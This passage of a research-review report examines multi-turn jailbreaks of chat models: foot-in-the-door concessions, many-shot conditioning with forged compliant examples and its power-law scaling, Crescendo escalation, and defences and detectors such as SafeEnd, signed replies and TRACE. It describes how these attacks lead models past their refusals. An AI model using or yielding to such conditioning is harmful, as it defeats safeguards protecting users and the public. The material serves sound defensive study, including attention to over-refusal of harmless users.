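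However, when Jordan tested six of the models on requests they had refused in public test collections, a harmless opening question made no difference or helped slightly. Most of those requests, like the Wharton ones, asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. A sober factual opening may discourage a model from offering opinions without affecting how it handles a request for chemistry instructions.

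Another condition tested whether any refusal would have the same effect. The model first refused a large request on an unrelated subject, then received the small one. Compliance was higher after the related refusal than after the unrelated one on all nine models, and the difference was significant on seven. Jordan attributes the difference to the concession. But in the unrelated condition, the subject also changed between the two requests, which might lower compliance by itself. As Jordan acknowledges, separating the two effects would require another condition in which the model first answers a harmless question on an unrelated subject.

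Jordan suggests that a model continues the policy set out in its previous reply, so the effect of a refusal depends on what it covers. A model that declines to say that a ranking is objective can still offer an opinion without contradicting itself, but a refusal to write instructions also covers shorter instructions. The results on the public test collections fit this, since no model became significantly more willing to answer those requests after refusing a larger version. But when Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material as requests for an explanation of the same topic, the models consistently answered 263 of them.

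Opus 5's conversations contain another hint of precedent. It often answered part of the large request instead of refusing outright. It granted the small request 42.3% of the time after an outright refusal and at least 97% of the time otherwise. Some of this gap probably arises because the questions that Opus 5 found easier in the large version were also easier in the small one.

The evidence so far slightly favours precedent, at least for requests like those in the Wharton study, where an earlier answer made a later one more likely. But none of these experiments was designed to compare the three explanations.

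### An experiment that would separate them

A direct test would keep the final request the same and vary only what comes before it. Each explanation, taken alone, predicts a different pattern of compliance compared with the same request with nothing before it.

| Before the final request | Habit of consistency | Precedent | Topical context |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model answers an easier related request | Rises | Rises | Rises |
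| The model agrees to the easier request, but the user moves on before it answers | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| The model answers an equally sensitive request on an unrelated subject | Rises | Rises | Little change |
| The user supplies the same information as reference material | Little change | Little change | Rises |
| The transcript attributes the same question and answer to another assistant | Little change | Rises | Rises |

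The top row is the Wharton treatment, whose result all three explanations predict equally well. The next row resembles the group in Freedman and Fraser's experiment who agreed to answer questions but were never asked any. More than one explanation may be partly right, in which case the size of each increase would matter more than whether there was one.

Several precautions would make the results easier to interpret. The added passages should be of similar length, and another control should begin with a harmless exchange on an unrelated subject, since any earlier turn may affect the answer. The researchers should run the top row both with scripted answers and with the model's own. Judges should come from different companies than the model under test, as in Jordan's study. The final requests must be ones the model sometimes refuses. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini usually refused five of the six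 Wharton requests when asked directly, while GPT-5.6 sol usually refused only one, which leaves little room for an early agreement to increase its compliance.

### The trace of two requests

The transcript of a foot-in-the-door attempt may contain only a question, a full answer, and a related but more sensitive question. A detector can't measure a trend from only two requests. Some automated attacks called foot-in-the-door take more steps, and Jordan cites average success rates of 84% to 94% for them. But they move from innocuous requests to harmful ones, so they are also cases of gradual escalation and leave a longer series of requests to measure.

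A detector would need to look at different parts of the transcript depending on which of the three explanations is right. If a habit of consistency is responsible, the detector could look for users who get the model to agree to help before saying what they want. If precedent is responsible, the model's first answer is the important part, especially if it answers a question the model would often have refused. If topical context is responsible, the sign may be a growing amount of text on the subject rather than any particular turn. Whether exploiting any of these tendencies is manipulation is a separate question.

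Even when a transcript has the foot-in-the-door pattern and the model complied, the early request may have made no difference. In the Wharton study, the models complied with 47% of direct requests and 83% of requests that followed an easier one. If the easier request never caused a refusal, 47 of every 83 successful foot-in-the-door conversations, or 57%, would have succeeded without it. For Haiku 4.5, which complied with most of the direct requests, the share would be about 84%.

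## What does a long run of examples do to a model?

Many-shot conditioning gives a model dozens or hundreds of earlier answers that can act as precedents. It relies on in-context learning, in which a model picks up a behaviour from examples in its input without changing its weights, the numerical values it acquired in training. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) gives the example of a model that reads a list of English words with their French translations and then translates the next English word into French.

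In a jailbreak, the examples show an assistant answering requests that the model would normally refuse, and the user's real request comes last. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explains that this became practical only recently because context windows grew. At the start of 2023, a context window held about 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, and a year later some held a million.

### The power law

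Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, discovered that the effect grows in a regular way. They measured the probability that a model assigns to a particular unwanted response after n examples, then took the negative of its logarithm. The result, called the negative log-likelihood, is 0 when the response is certain and large when it is very unlikely. Its average over many requests, L, falls roughly as follows:

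L(n) ≈ C × n^(−α)

C is the value of L after one example, and α determines how quickly L falls with further examples. On a graph with logarithmic scales, L follows a straight line with slope −α. The full formula adds a constant, K, and L never goes below it.

Here is an invented illustration, in which the unwanted response is the single word "yes", C is 8 and α is 0.5.

| Examples | L | Probability of "yes" |
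|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 64 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

Every fourfold increase in the number of examples halves L. The probability hardly changes at first, so a safety test with only a few examples could miss the problem. On Claude 2.0, an Anthropic model from 2023, attacks that failed completely with five examples worked consistently with 256. Any exact wording of an answer longer than one word is unlikely, so L shows the trend better than it shows how often the model complies.

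The formula also helps compare defences. Bringing L down to 1 takes C^(1/α) examples, which is 64 in the illustration. A defence that doubled C would raise that number to 256, while one that halved α would raise it to 4,096. If α were zero, extra examples would have no effect.

Anil and colleagues found that safety training mostly raised C and left α unchanged, even when they trained a model specifically to resist many-shot attacks, so an attacker could still succeed with a longer run of examples. They also found the same kind of curve on harmless tasks, such as trivia and logic questions, which suggests that the attack uses the model's ordinary ability to learn from examples. If so, a defence that removed the weakness might also damage that ability.

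### Flattening the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery tried to reduce α in one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by combining two changes. They assumed that the company running the model removes the markers for user and assistant text from whatever a user submits, so an attacker has to make up substitutes. They also fine-tuned the model, changing its weights through further training.

The fine-tuning used about 4,000 training examples. Some were many-shot attacks that ended with a proper reply instead of another bad one. Half of these attacks used the real markers and half used made-up ones. The rest of the training examples were ordinary conversations and number sequences, included to preserve the model's ability to chat and to learn from examples.

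They tested the result on three collections of harmful requests and one in which the assistant insults the user. The table gives the percentage of final answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of two judge models, rated as appropriate. The attacks contained 28 examples for the third collection and 48 for the others.

| Collection | Neither change | Markers stripped | Fine-tuned | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
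| Harmful requests, first | 56 | 99 | 98 | 98 |
| Harmful requests, second | 71 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Harmful requests, third | 79 | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Insults | 4 | 27 | 100 | 99 |

Fine-tuning also flattened the curve, which Anil and colleagues had not managed to do. For insults, α fell to about zero. For the first collection of harmful requests, some slope remained, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that about 256 examples would jailbreak the fine-tuned model if its context could hold that many.

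Ackerman and Panickssery credit their success to the made-up markers in the training data, but the length of the training attacks may matter as much. Anil and colleagues trained on attacks with up to ten examples and tested with up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks with up to 49 harmful examples, or 65 insults, and tested with no more than 48, so the test attacks were no longer than those in training. Their context was limited to 8,192 tokens, so they could not test whether the curve stays flat over hundreds of examples.

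Stripping the markers may work less well on larger models. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect their small model resisted partly because it couldn't interpret the unfamiliar substitutes. When Anil and colleagues changed the markers in attacks on Claude 2.0, α stayed much the same and the attacks appeared to become more effective.

The fine-tuning had few side effects. The model refused fewer harmless requests than before and learned a new task from examples just as well. But the judges preferred the original model's replies in side-by-side comparisons of ordinary conversations.

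### Examples as a small dose of fine-tuning

Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights in small steps, each making the answers in the training data slightly more probable. In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that examples in the context have a similar effect, but only while the model is processing that context.

They tracked how two small models represented a fixed harmful request as more examples preceded it. To compare the representations, they reduced each to two coordinates chosen to capture the main differences within a set of harmful and harmless requests. After one example, the request lay among the harmful ones. It moved further from them with two, four and eight examples, and after 16 it lay among the harmless ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues had seen a similar shift in the model's own answers at the end of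 Crescendo conversations.

To explain the movement, Chen and colleagues start from earlier work on how these models process context. Part of the network, called attention, brings in information from earlier text, and other layers then transform the result using fixed weights. The earlier work showed that adding context can have the same effect as leaving it out and slightly changing those weights. Chen and colleagues treat this apparent change as the one that fine-tuning on the examples would cause. Let θ stand for the weights, η for a small step size, and gᵢ for the change in the weights that would make the answer in example i less likely. After N examples, the model behaves as if its weights were

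θ − (η/N) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N)

although the real weights are still θ. The minus sign means that the harmful answers become more likely.

Chen and colleagues largely assume the match with fine-tuning, which is the weak point of their account. They define the effect of the context as a fine-tuning step and work out the consequences, though they acknowledge that this is an approximation. Their formula also divides by N, so it averages the examples instead of adding them up. Sixteen similar examples would move the model no further than one unless η also grew, but they want to explain why more examples have a larger effect.

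Anil and colleagues cite theoretical work that could also explain the movement. It treats a model as inferring from its context what kind of text it is reading. On this account, each example is further evidence that the assistant in the text answers everything, so a longer run should again have a stronger effect.

### A defence with one example

The fine-tuning account led to a simple defence called SafeEnd. If examples of compliance make the model more likely to comply with a harmful request, an example of refusal should make it less likely. SafeEnd therefore inserts one fixed exchange, a harmful request followed by a refusal, between the user's final request and the model's answer. It needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals. Chen and colleagues argue that one refusal can outweigh many examples of compliance because safety training has taught the model to react to all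 kinds of harmful requests in nearly the same way.

The table shows how often attacks succeeded on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, according to an automated judge.

| Model | Many-shot, undefended | Many-shot, with SafeEnd | Crescendo, undefended | Crescendo, with SafeEnd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.5% | 4.2% | 77.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.5% | 3.5% | 48.8% | 0.0% |
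| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% | 46.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% | 57.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now superseded, already resisted most many-shot attacks, so the defence had less room to improve them. The undefended figures are also somewhat uncertain. Chen and colleagues say they come from attacks with 32 examples, but in their separate test of attack length, Qwen went from 22.0% with 32 examples to 39.5% with longer runs. With the defence, lengthening the attack to 256 examples made little difference for any of the four models in that test.

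SafeEnd rarely caused unnecessary refusals. On two sets of harmless prompts designed to expose overcautious models, it raised the refusal rates of Llama and Qwen by 0.2 to 1.6 percentage points. Another defence, which retrains the model, raised them by 6.3 to 19 points.

These results are good evidence for the defence but weaker evidence for the theory behind it. A sum of pushes is the same in any order, but many-shot attacks on Llama succeeded 58.0% of the time with the added refusal at the start of the context, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Models of this type also process text in order, so anything added after a request can affect how the model processes later text but not how it represented the request.

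A simpler explanation is that models give extra weight to recent text, and SafeEnd makes the most recent text a refusal. That would explain SafeEnd's success against Crescendo, which contains no run of harmful examples. It also fits an earlier experiment by Anil and colleagues with attacks of 205 examples. Adding refusals at the start reduced their success rate only from 61% to 54%, while adding written warnings at both the start and the end reduced it to 2%.

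### Replies the model never wrote

A many-shot attack fills a transcript with question-and-answer pairs, often in an identical format. The pairs don't build on one another. Anil and colleagues put theirs in random order, which would ruin a Crescendo conversation. A detector therefore has no trend to measure, but it can look for the repetition. Sometimes the entire run is in one message, and then even a check on single messages could find it.

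The replies in these pairs are usually forged, since the model would have refused most of the questions. The company running the model could detect this by comparing the assistant's side of a transcript with its own record of what the model wrote. Or it could attach a signature to each reply, a code that only the company can produce and that stops matching if anyone alters the text.

Providers already do something similar for thinking blocks, which are encrypted records of the reasoning behind Claude's answers. AWS's *Thinking encryption* describes a signature that Amazon's cloud service uses to verify that Claude generated a block. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a stricter check on the company's newest models. When a developer sends a block back, the system returns an error if the instructions, tools or earlier messages differ from the ones that produced it.

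Anthropic introduced this check to stop people from extracting Claude's reasoning to train other models, and it doesn't prevent forged conversations. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed, and the request then goes through. A conversation invented from scratch contains no blocks to verify. Anthropic still allows developers to write earlier replies themselves, although they can no longer write the opening of the model's next reply with its models since Claude 4.5.

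Of the three patterns, many-shot conditioning offers the clearest fact to check, which is whether the model wrote the replies attributed to it. People can disagree about whether a series of questions is escalating, but checking who wrote a reply requires no guess about what the sender wants. Forgery is not strictly a content-based mark, though, because a careful forgery reads exactly like a real reply. To detect one, the checker needs a record or a signature as well as the transcript.

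A forged reply also shows only that the model didn't write it, and there are ordinary reasons for someone else to write the assistant's side. Developers supply sample answers to teach a model a format or a tone. They also replace old messages with summaries to save space, and Anthropic acknowledges on its page about thinking blocks that changing earlier messages has legitimate uses. A provider that rejected every reply its model had not written would block these uses. Forged replies are a stronger sign of manipulation in a consumer chat app, where users normally can't write the assistant's replies. Anil and colleagues noted in 2024 that neither ChatGPT nor Claude's app let users insert an invented history.

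A forged reply that explains how to build a weapon is far more concerning than one that converts dates into another format, but a guardrail can detect that difference from the text, whoever wrote it.

The check is also easy to avoid, because a user can put an invented dialogue inside their own message, where none of it is presented as the model's recorded output. Anil and colleagues sent their examples this way, as one long query. The provider then has to recognise the dialogue by its form.

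Verifying replies would do little against the other two patterns. Crescendo builds on answers the model really gave. If the attacker deletes a refusal, a signature would not reveal the deletion, because removing the latest exchange leaves every earlier reply unchanged. In the Wharton test of commitment, the check would have caught the scripted first answer, but it would not flag a real answer that a user got by persuading the model to grant a small request.

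Even a perfect check for forged replies would miss some failures. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that a long context can weaken some models' refusals even when the text filling it is harmless.

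## How well can detectors recognise these conversations?

When a real user escalates gradually, or gets a small request granted before making a larger one, the model writes its own replies, so a check for forged replies finds nothing and a detector has to work from the text of the conversation. Some researchers measure the path a conversation takes. Others train a classifier on thousands of complete conversations, or train the chat model itself to look for signs of manipulation before it answers. All these approaches have produced impressive figures, but these depend heavily on which conversations the researchers compared.

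### Measuring the path

*PSYCHOPASS* (Ozmen and Majumdar, 2026) treats a conversation as a path through space. A program called an encoder converts each message, from the user or the model, into about 4,000 numbers that serve as coordinates. Messages with similar content get nearby points, and joining the points in order gives the path. The paper uses two encoders. One assigns weights to the words in a message, and the other uses a language model to represent the message's meaning.

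Among other things, they measured:

- path length, L, the sum of the distances between consecutive messages;
- displacement, D, the straight-line distance from the first message to the last;
- directness, D/L, which is 1 for a straight path and close to 0 for one that ends near its start.

Suppose a message had only two coordinates. Two conversations of four messages might then look like this:

| Path | Points | L | D | D/L |
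|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (3,0) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Wandering | (0,0), (1,0), (1,1), (0,1) | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |

An escalating attack and a well-planned lesson might both resemble the straight path, because each request moves towards a fixed goal. Path length also depends heavily on the number of messages. If the straight conversation continued for four more messages in the same direction, L would rise from 3 to 7 while D/L stayed at 1.

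Dependence on conversation length nearly spoiled a study by Ozmen and Majumdar, who ran 7,525 automated Crescendo attacks against four models. Each attack stopped when an AI judge decided it had succeeded, or after eight turns. About 70% succeeded, after 3.3 turns on average. Two simple classifiers then predicted success from the conversation's path with an AUC of 0.991. But every failed attack had exactly eight turns, so the number of turns was almost entirely sufficient to predict the outcome. Removing the turn count from the classifiers' inputs made no difference, because path length supplied the same information. Mishra and colleagues had found a similar flaw in CoSafe.

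Ozmen and Majumdar identified the problem and repeated the test using only the first six turns of each conversation. The AUC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the encoder and classifier. The classifiers found about two-thirds of the successful attacks, but only about 30% of the attacks they flagged went on to succeed.

Even this result applies to an unusual group of conversations. Only 2,926 were long enough for the second test, and 21.9% of them were successful attacks. These counts imply that the test included nearly all the failures but only about 640 of the roughly 5,200 successes, the slowest 12%. Some of those probably succeeded in the sixth turn, in which case the data included the harmful reply. With only the first five turns, before any of these attacks had succeeded, the AUC in the best setup was 0.67. With the first two turns it was 0.61, which is a weak signal.

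The study also estimates how much of the original result came from length. It assumes that the scores of successful and failed attacks follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. Then

AUC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.991 corresponds to a d of 3.35, and 0.700 to a d of 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squares add up, so shape accounts for 0.74²/3.35², or about 5%, and length for the other 95%. This is only a rough estimate, since the two AUCs come from different sets of conversations and the lengths of the failed attacks form a single spike at eight turns.

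Ozmen and Majumdar also prove that a classifier using one such measure can keep its error rate below exp(−d²/8), and offer this to explain why a few turns are enough. At the separation they observed, a d of 0.74, that limit is 93%. Guessing is wrong only half the time, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the classifier would do better than guessing.

It is also unclear what the remaining signal represents, and no group of measures mattered in every setup. One of the more useful measures was the longest unbroken decline in a coordinate, which Ozmen and Majumdar interpret as the model gradually conceding. But with the word-based encoder, each coordinate is the weight of one word, so a decline means only that the word never became more prominent from one message to the next.

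A more basic limitation is that all 7,525 conversations were attacks, so the study tested whether path measures can predict which attacks will succeed, but not whether attacks follow different paths from ordinary conversations. A company would also want to detect attacks that are going to fail. The comparison with Llama Guard 4 is not very informative for the same reason. After four turns, Llama Guard predicted which attacks would succeed with an AUC of 0.49, compared with 0.65 for the path measures. But Llama Guard is designed to detect unsafe content, so it might still be able to distinguish attacks from harmless conversations.

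Yan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDream*, did compare attacks with benign conversations, which they matched to the attacks by topic. Instead of the messages' coordinates, their detector follows the internal representations of a small language model as it reads the conversation. At each turn it estimates the risk of a harmful reply and adds the new evidence to a running total:

Gₜ = max(0, Gₜ₋₁ + Λₜ − κ)

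Λₜ is the risk at turn t, expressed as log-odds, and κ is its average in benign conversations. The detector keeps a running total of Λₜ − κ and resets it to 0 whenever it would go negative. If Λₜ exceeds κ by 0.5 at every turn, the total reaches 2 after four turns. If the differences are 0.5, −0.7, 0.4 and −0.6, the total goes to 0.5, 0, 0.4 and 0. Small excesses therefore add up if they persist, while ordinary fluctuations cancel out. When the total gets close to the alarm level, the detector also simulates a few more turns, some with messages typical of attacks and some with benign ones. It raises the alarm early if the simulated attacks push the total much higher.

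On three collections of conversations, Yan and colleagues' detector had an AUC of 0.908 to 0.915 and a false-positive rate of 6.6% to 8.0%. On average, it raised the alarm just over one turn before the first harmful reply. These results are better evidence than Ozmen and Majumdar's that risk accumulates in a way a detector can track. But Yan and colleagues trained the risk estimate on replies that other classifiers had rated harmful or harmless. The detector therefore forecasts harmful content, and its success does not show that attacks have a distinctive shape.

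### Learning from whole conversations

Hu and colleagues, who work at the security company Zscaler, had a classifier learn the useful patterns from 98,626 conversations, about half of them jailbreaks. They count each message as a turn, so 24 of their turns are 12 in this report.

The classifier has two levels. The first is a small language model that reads each message separately, up to 256 tokens, and produces a summary of the message and a representation of each token. The second level receives the summaries of the last 24 messages, in order and marked by speaker. It compares these summaries, checks individual words where they seem important, and calculates the probability that the conversation is a jailbreak. The classifier doesn't use the model's final reply, so a company could act before sending that reply.

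The main reason for using two levels is to reduce computation. A language model compares every token with every other token. For 24 full messages, or 6,144 tokens, that makes about 38 million comparisons in each layer. Processing the messages separately takes about 1.6 million comparisons per layer, and the second level adds relatively few.

On the 14,038 test conversations, the classifier reached 95.9% precision and 92.1% recall. The best alternative, the general-purpose model Claude Opus 4.7, reached 90.6% precision and 78.3% recall. Hu and colleagues also removed parts of the classifier to see what each contributed.

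| Version | Recall | False-positive rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92.1% | 2.8% | 0.987 |
| Compares summaries, cannot look back at words | 90.8% | 5.1% | 0.980 |
| Looks back at words, cannot compare summaries | 78.3% | 3.0% | 0.967 |
| Averages the summaries | 75.6% | 4.6% | 0.960 |

The last version uses an average, which is the same in any order, so it cannot detect escalation, yet its AUC was still 0.960. Most of the difference between the two classes must therefore lie in what the messages contain. Comparing the summaries raised recall by about 15 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from giving more weight to the important messages. Shuffling the messages before giving them to the complete classifier would show how much it depends on their order.

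Relying on structure alone seems to increase false alarms. In the second row, the classifier without access to the words raised nearly twice as many as the complete version. Hu and colleagues attribute this to benign instructional conversations, whose structure resembles that of an attack.

How much the 2.8% false-positive rate means depends on the 8,182 benign conversations behind it.

| Type of benign conversation | Number | Share |
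|---|---|---|
| General conversations from four public collections | 6,665 | 81% |
| Generated to resemble attacks in structure, length or politeness | 1,056 | 13% |
| On sensitive subjects, such as security testing | 382 | 5% |
| Other | 79 | 1% |

The largest public collection, UltraChat, supplied 2,937 conversations, all synthetic. Sheta and colleagues found with another detector that synthetic conversations can be easier to tell from attacks than real conversations are. The next largest, WildChat, supplied 2,800 real exchanges with ChatGPT. All four public collections also contributed to the training data. Hu and colleagues removed test conversations that matched a training example in full or in part, but the test still consisted largely of the kinds of material used in training.

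Only 1,438 benign conversations resembled attacks or dealt with sensitive subjects. The classifier wrongly flagged about 230 benign conversations, which the study does not break down by source. If all of them were in this difficult group, its false alarm rate would be 16%. The overall rate is therefore weak evidence of how the classifier would treat the pharmacy student.

Hu and colleagues generated 3,211 of the 5,856 jailbreaks (55%), so the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of generated text as well as the attacks. Many of the jailbreaks do not escalate. In 729, a single hostile message interrupts an otherwise benign conversation, and another 318 consist of attempts to override the model's instructions. Detecting these is useful, but it does not show that the classifier can recognise gradual escalation. Hu and colleagues do not report recall separately for each type of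 attack.

### Naming the signs

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trained a chat model to assess the conversation before each reply. The assessment is hidden from the user and begins with a search for 11 cues in four families.

| Family | Cues |
|---|---|
| Social engineering | Building rapport, emotional pressure, claims of authority, academic pretexts |
| Structure | Gradual escalation, splitting a task into harmless parts, approaching a target through a related subject |
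| Reframing | Hypothetical or fictional framing, presenting the request as normal |
| Evasion | Using earlier refusals or concessions as leverage, disguising the request |

Most of these can appear in a single message. Escalation, task-splitting and leverage from earlier refusals need more than one turn.

The model then makes the strongest case it can for a benign reading of the conversation and for an adversarial one, and rates the plausibility of each from 1 to 10. The two ratings are independent, so an ambiguous conversation might get 6 and 6, while one with little evidence either way might get 2 and 2. A single probability of attack would not show this difference. Finally, the model gives the conversation a score that determines the model's action.

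| Score | Meaning | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Benign | Answer |
| 2 | Sensitive but benign | Answer |
| 3 | Heading towards harm, though the current request does not require harmful content | Answer with caution |
| 4 | A disguised request for harmful content | Decline |
| 5 | An openly harmful request | Decline |

A cautious answer gives general information and withholds practical details that would help with the suspected goal.

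Miah and colleagues started with 4,000 conversations generated by five automated attacks, 2,400 ordinary ones and 600 harmless ones on sensitive subjects. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write an assessment of the conversation so far after each user message. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate these assessments, then trained it further by trial and error, rewarding it for matching Claude's cues and scores and for acting consistently with them. The penalty for a score one point too low was twice the penalty for a score one point too high.

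They tested the result with seven automated attacks, each aimed at 120 harmful goals, and with two collections of harmless prompts that cautious models often refuse.

| Version of the model | Attack success, average | Crescendo success | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 74.9% | 74.2% | 93.0% |
| With an adapted Llama Guard 3 | 55.1% | 49.1% | 90.3% |
| STAIR | 31.4% | 10.0% | 53.1% |
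| TRACE | 14.5% | 14.2% | 93.3% |

STAIR, the best of the six competing defences on average, also reasons about safety before it answers. It resisted Crescendo slightly better than TRACE did but refused nearly half of the harmless prompts, whereas TRACE answered as many of them as the undefended model did.

TRACE's advantage against attacks comes partly from having been trained on five of the seven attacks in the test, while STAIR was trained only on single prompts. An automated foot-in-the-door attack that neither had seen succeeded on 20.0% of goals with TRACE and 24.2% with STAIR. The other unseen attack succeeded on 19.2% and 20.0%, a difference of one goal out of 120. So against unfamiliar attacks, TRACE protects about as well as STAIR, and its clearest advantage is that it makes far fewer unnecessary refusals.

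However, both collections contain only single prompts, so those refusal rates cannot show whether TRACE would refuse someone who reached a sensitive question in small steps.

Miah and colleagues report that TRACE found at least one cue in 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns in attacks, while the rate stayed near zero in benign conversations. They conclude that the cues respond to manipulative framing rather than sensitive topics. But they describe the benign conversations as fully benign and tested sensitive prompts separately, so this comparison can't show which of the two the cues respond to. The rise across turns may also be partly a selection effect, because an attack that TRACE failed to recognise could succeed early and contribute no seventh turn.

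The evidence that the benign reading matters is stronger. Among turns where the adversarial reading scored 5 or 6, TRACE mostly declined when the benign reading scored 2 and mostly answered when it scored 8. This held for both attacks and harmless prompts.

### What do the labels mean?

A detector learns to reproduce the labels on its training examples, and a test measures how well it predicts the labels on new examples. These studies label different things.

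| Study | What a positive label means |
|---|---|
| Ozmen and Majumdar | One AI judge decided that the attack had succeeded |
| Yan and colleagues | At least two of three classifiers rated a reply as harmful |
| Hu and colleagues | An attempted attack in some sources, a successful one in others |
| Miah and colleagues | An AI annotator judged that the conversation was heading towards harm or asking for it |

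If an attacker escalates for eight turns and the model refuses the final request, the conversation is positive when the label means an attempt and negative when it means a success. An innocent question that draws out dangerous instructions is negative under the first label and positive under the second.

A detector that does well on one kind of label may do poorly on another. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that a score that detected harmful intent well could rank successful attacks below failed ones. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes that early studies counted any answer that did not open with a standard refusal as a success, while later ones look for harmful content or check whether the answer fulfils the request. These last two tests can give different results, because an answer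 can contain offensive language without helping the attacker.

Hu and colleagues label a training conversation as a jailbreak if manipulation has drawn harmful content from the model in any reply, including the last. But their classifier makes its decision without seeing the last reply. If two conversations were identical up to that point, and the model then refused in one and complied in the other, the classifier would have to give both the same score, even if only one was labelled a jailbreak.

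Qiu and Li tested one detection method under two labelling standards. In one of their collections, each label applies to a question and its answer together, so the same question can be safe with one answer and unsafe with another. In their collection of coded conversations, the label depends on the user's goal. The method performed reasonably well on both, but it learned to recognise harmful answers in the first and harmful goals in the second.

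Labelling the direction of a conversation also requires deciding when the label should become positive. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of AI agents that work through a computer's command line, marks as harmful only the steps that carry out the harm. Labelling every step of a malicious task as harmful would make it difficult to decide when to intervene, while treating the preparation as benign understates its risk. A detector of gradual escalation has to give a warning during the preparation, which the study labels as negative.

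One remedy, proposed in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026), is to label intent and content separately over the whole conversation. The labels then distinguish conversations where the user sought harmful material and the model refused from those where a benign request led to harmful material, perhaps from a document the model had retrieved. A company can decide which of these cases to act on. Separate labels make the judgements clearer, but someone still has to infer the user's intent.

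TRACE's cues also depend on that inference, although they name things a reader can point to in the transcript. Gradual escalation, for example, requires the conversation to narrow towards "increasingly specific harmful or policy-sensitive content". A history lesson that narrows just as steadily towards the causes of one battle does not count. An annotator therefore has to judge where the conversation is going before deciding whether it is escalating.

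The definition of task-splitting applies only when the parts are "being intentionally assembled into a harmful whole", and it excludes ordinary step-by-step questions. Other definitions also refer to purpose. Building rapport counts only if it seems to prepare for later compliance, and a claim of authority counts only if the user uses it as leverage.

With an agreed standard of harm, a reader can judge from the text alone whether a conversation is moving towards harmful content, so this version of escalation could still be a content-based mark. But the reader has to guess whether the sender is assembling the pieces intentionally. The scoring model has to make the same guess, because it is instructed to treat the whole conversation as evidence of underlying intent.

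Under these rules, the pharmacy student's last question gets a 2 if the conversation still looks credibly benign in purpose, and a 3 if the earlier questions have made a harmful direction apparent. With a 3, the student gets a vaguer answer about the dangerous dose. The poisoner who sends the same messages should get the same score, because TRACE can detect only whether a conversation looks intentional.

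People can apply the rules consistently. Two trained graduate students independently labelled 200 partial conversations, and their agreement on the score was 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Each also agreed closely with Claude, at 0.86 and 0.84. The students were less consistent about the cues. On average, about 71% of the cues marked by at least one student were marked by both. But all three annotators followed the same definitions, so their agreement cannot show whether they were right about what users wanted.

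The label in TRACE's data depends on where a conversation leads, as the 600 sensitive but harmless conversations show most clearly. To make these, Miah and colleagues took prompts that sound alarming but deserve an answer, and had a language model write up to three earlier turns that escalate towards each one. TRACE therefore learned from escalating conversations with both labels. That is sensible training for a defence, but it means that TRACE's results are not evidence that escalation alone indicates manipulation.

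## Which harmless conversations have the same shape?

Miah and colleagues had a language model write the harmless escalating conversations in their training data. People also have such conversations when they study, do research, write fiction, conduct interviews or try to correct a misunderstanding.

### Lessons, research, interviews and fiction

A lesson moves towards a fixed goal in small steps, usually from simple to hard, as a Crescendo conversation does. *The Path to Conversational AI Tutors* (2026) describes how human tutors start with leading questions or general prompts and give more direct help, such as a worked example, when a student gets stuck. *Representation Learning to Study Temporal Dynamics in Tutorial Scaffolding* (2026) found that tutors' early messages stayed close to the wording of the problem, while students' messages came closer to the wording of the solution as they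 progressed.

When the tutor is a chat model, the student can also press for the answer. Mishra and colleagues describe a student who asks for hints, then for more specific guidance, and finally gets the full solution. A school may want to prevent that, but the student is not asking for anything dangerous.

When someone researches a topic, their questions narrow because each answer supplies names and dates for the next question. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that when chat models search the web to answer users, successive queries contain more exact dates, places and names. The models wrote these queries, not the users, but people who look something up in stages probably narrow their questions in the same way.

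Interviews also resemble Crescendo in that later questions depend on earlier answers. *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation* (2025) examined 146 follow-up questions from interviews about what people need from a product. The interviewer could not have formed 75 of them (51%) without at least one earlier statement.

Interviewers and people seeking counselling also tend to build trust before they reach the hardest subject, and building rapport is one of TRACE's cues. In a small survey for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), 13 of 32 users said a chatbot had refused them while they were seeking help such as therapy, coaching or companionship.

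Requests for fiction get darker as the plot develops, for example from a quiet village to a feud to a murder. Real attacks also often use role-play and invented characters as disguises, so the wording of harmless fiction can look suspicious too. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tested a program that searches users' messages for suspicious phrases and scores a conversation higher if the phrases recur, come from several categories or grow more serious. The program flagged 121 of 10,000 real conversations from WildChat (1.2%), and Corll found that these false alarms came from role-play, creative writing and discussions of what AI systems can do.

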